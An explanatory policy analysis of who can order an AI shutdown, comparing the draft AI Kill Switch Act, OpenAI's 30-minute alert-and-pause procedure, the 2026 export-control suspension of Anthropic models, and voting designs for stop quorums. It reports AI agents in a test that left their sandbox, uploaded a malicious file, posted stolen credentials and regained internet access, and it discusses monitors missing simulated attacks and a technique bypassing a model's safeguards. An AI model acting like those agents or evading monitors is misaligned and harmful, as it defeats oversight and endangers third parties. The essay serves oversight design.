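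Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A Senate bill with a similar aim, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had failed to pass in September, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

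Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced, limits these rules to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. They apply only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

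The Secretary can order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
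- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The Secretary could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. A court might have to settle the question, and changing the voting threshold would not make the trigger clearer.

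### Consultation or consent

The draft bill gives the power to step in only to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must act "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), uses the same wording, but Giella describes the bill as letting all three officials step in. Consultation normally means asking for advice, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could go ahead over the other two officials' objections. "In coordination with" would be more ambiguous, because it could mean either keeping the others informed or getting their agreement.

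The table compares the possible readings with a two-of-three rule, which is not in the bill. It reuses the earlier illustrative figures of a 1% annual chance that an attacker corrupts or impersonates a given official and a 5% chance that an official is unreachable in an emergency.

| Rule | False signers needed to forge a stop | Absences needed to block one | Forged stop, per year | Blocked stop, per emergency |
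|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary decides alone | 1 | 1 (the Secretary) | 1% | 5% |
| Secretary decides, but must hear from both others first | 1 | 1 (any of the three) | 1% | 14% |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 (any of the three) | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Any two of the three can order a stop | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The second reading is the worst because the other officials can delay a genuine order by not responding, even though their objections cannot prevent a false one. Congress could remove the risk of delay by letting the Secretary consult them afterwards in an emergency.

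If the officials failed independently, a two-of-three rule would be better on both counts than leaving the decision to the Secretary. But they might not, because the President can dismiss all three and could press them all to order an unjustified stop or to refuse a justified one. No voting rule would then help. Protecting against this pressure would require keyholders whom the President cannot dismiss.

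### From the order to the machines

The company would still have to carry out the order and confirm that it had done so. The department would then check by audit, remote data or inspection. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. That maximum equals $7.3 billion a year, so the fine would be smaller than the revenue from keeping a model running if the model brings in more than that. The Attorney General could also go to court to enforce the order.

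The slowest step may be reporting the incident, which comes before the order. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, whereas the Hugging Face attack spread in about a day. The Secretary could act sooner on information from other sources.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and the model would stay off meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and no answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken stop could therefore last a week before the company could be sure of a decision, and longer if it had to go to court. To limit the harm, the draft directs the Secretary to consider milder requirements, such as slowing the model down or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For a hospital, such a backup could matter more than how many officials must agree.

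According to Giella, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has criticized the focus on shutdown, arguing that models cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. Monitoring addresses the delay before a stop order, but someone still needs the authority to act on what the monitors find.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic about recent security failures. OpenAI replied in a letter dated 31 August, which Casar published two days later. The letter said that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also pointed lawmakers to a blog post that gives the time allowed for checking an alert.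 OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the procedure more fully:

1. An AI monitor examines a model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
2. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. They can end the experiment immediately.
3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

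If every step takes as long as allowed, the activity continues for an hour plus the time needed to halt the machines. The second half-hour protects against unnecessary halts but delays necessary ones. On 11 July the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and posted stolen credentials to their shared message board at 05:04. An alert triggered by the upload could have come too late to prevent the credentials from being posted.

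OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time to respond. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of attack might take longer to detect.

Under the procedure, responders who answer but cannot decide should pause the run. If nobody answers, the run continues, at least until OpenAI finishes the system it was building in August to terminate evaluations automatically. Once that system works, someone who disrupts the paging service could halt a harmless experiment. That risk is reasonable for a research run, which can usually wait, but stopping automatically could be dangerous if a hospital were using the model.

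OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify how many teams must agree that an alert is false. If all three must agree, any one of them can force a pause by expressing doubt. If one team's finding is enough, a mistake by that team can let a dangerous run continue. In August OpenAI was still clarifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

The July attack shows why the restart rule matters. After agents caused an outage in a software service, the security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume. The rebuilt service came online on 6 July, and agents regained internet access through it within two days. A different team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or its significance. Requiring a signature from someone on the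 team that saw the May activity might have prevented the restart, but requiring more signatures from people who had never heard of the message board would not have.

Every stop under this procedure also depends on either the monitor or a person noticing something. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring caught eight attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack in each trial, it would miss the same attack all ten times only about once in a thousand. Running the same monitor repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different one.

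### Two models withdrawn and restored

The US government used a different power to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

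A US government order restricted access to Fable 5 for some users. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could therefore comply only by cutting off all users. A quorum may likewise authorize a narrow stop that its controllers can carry out only as a complete one.

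The government partly reversed the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). About 200 firms had been using the model earlier that month, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

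The Commerce Department was a quorum with a single keyholder for both the stop and the restart. Using one authority for both avoids a restart by people who don't know why the system was stopped. This arrangement offers no protection if that authority is corrupt or mistaken, because neither decision needs anyone else's signature.

In practice, resuming service required more parties than stopping it. Either the government or Anthropic could cut off users' access to the models, but both had to act to restore it. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for access to return there. Service stopped within hours and took 19 days to resume.

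The government had legal authority, so this was not a forged stop, but it may have been a mistaken one. The stop followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in the order. If the account is right, requiring a second opinion from technical experts might have prevented the stop, but those experts could also have blocked a justified one.

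Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. Bove cites a Politico report that the company had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The order therefore succeeded because it was compulsory and the company obeyed it. Senators later warned in a letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that sudden disruptions from a "black-box" government process could drive customers to Chinese models. If enough customers moved, US authorities would have less power to stop the models people used.

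### Do AI modules need the one-third limit?

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes putting the voting inside the AI system. Several AI modules receive the same input, and the system acts only on an output that enough of them support. The design needs at least 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so four to tolerate one. The modules run in isolation and should differ in design, training data and hardware so that they do not all make the same mistakes.

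A simple majority vote could combine the modules' outputs, but deVadoss and Artzt recommend PBFT or a similar protocol for critical uses. One module proposes an output, and the others exchange messages to confirm that enough of them have received and accepted the same proposal. This prevents a malicious module from misleading the others by sending them conflicting messages. If the others keep outvoting a module, a supervisor can restart or replace it.

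The proposal is about what an AI system does next, while a stop quorum decides whether the system runs. A one-way stop needs only 2f + 1 members because two stop orders cannot conflict.

deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a robot with five modules could carry out a command after "at least 3 (or 4)" of them approve it. If one module may be compromised, two approvals are enough to keep it from issuing a dangerous command on its own. But four are needed if the modules must also never settle on two different commands. With three, two groups of approvers could have only the compromised module in common, and it could vote for both commands.

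In another example, five modules control a car, which brakes unless four of them vote to continue. If one module misclassifies a plastic bag as a person and votes to brake, the car drives on, but two votes to brake are enough to stop it. This two-of-five stop rule tolerates one false alarm, or three modules that fail to detect a pedestrian. If braking also required four votes, two modules that failed to detect the pedestrian could prevent it. The default therefore matters more here than whether there are 3f + 1 modules.

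deVadoss and Artzt also write that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as most modules are correct. This is too strong. Four of seven is a majority, but their own formula requires five of seven to work properly. Modules that follow the protocol can also agree on a wrong answer, and diverse designs may not do much to prevent this, since even models from different families tend to err together.

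### Halts that several states would sign

The European Commission and the US government can already stop the same model independently. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The June order shows that the US government can also cut off a US company's customers in Europe. For those customers, a false order from either authority is enough to remove the model, and a justified stop is missed only if both fail to act. The Commission has no such power over the model's use in the United States.

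The proposal for chip licences by Petrie and colleagues would let a group of governments control the same chips together. If five governments took part and each licence needed signatures from a majority, any three could keep the chips running, and any three could halt them by refusing to sign. Two governments acting in bad faith could therefore neither keep the chips running nor halt them without a third.

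States might not accept such a rule. A government whose companies own most of the chips would have strong reason to demand a veto over any halt. Another government might insist that every licence carry its signature, so that it could halt the chips alone. Negotiators would have to decide whether they worried more about a rival switching off their AI systems or about a rival keeping a dangerous system running.

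A signature rule also works only on chips that enforce it. Axios notes that CNAS wants countries to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips contain the licensing mechanism. A chip without it is like a controller that ignores every certificate. If one country made enough chips without the mechanism to run a dangerous model, signatures from all the other countries could not stop that model.

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The scale would not give anyone a vote on stopping a system, but it could make honest keyholders less likely to disagree about what counts as an emergency.

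### What outsiders can calculate

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. To work out how many failures an arrangement can withstand, an outsider would need to know who can order a stop, how many of them must agree, what happens if they don't answer, who carries out the order and who can reverse it. The table shows what is public about three arrangements.

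| Fact | Kill Switch Act, July draft | Export controls, June 2026 | OpenAI's procedure, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Department | Paged responders, number not stated |
| If they do not act | Model keeps running | Model keeps running | Run continues until automatic termination is ready |
| Time allowed | 15 days for the company's report | Order took effect immediately | 30 minutes to notify staff (a goal), then 30 to check |
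| Who carries it out | The company | The company | OpenAI |
| Who can reverse it | The Secretary or a court | Commerce Department | Not yet settled |

These facts are enough for a rough count, but a probability would also require knowing which keyholders depend on the same employer, building or messaging service, and how often keyholders have failed in drills and real incidents. Little of this is public. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. It had also neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. Outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Anthropic also did not release its logs or say how often its models had acted outside their permitted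 environment in the past year, according to Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

Governments also disclose little. The Next Web reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used its new power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each emergency order, but nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

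Some secrecy is justified, since a list of responders and their phone numbers would help an attacker decide whom to bribe or silence. But without naming anyone, a company could publish the number of keyholders, the threshold, the default when nobody answers, and the results of its drills.
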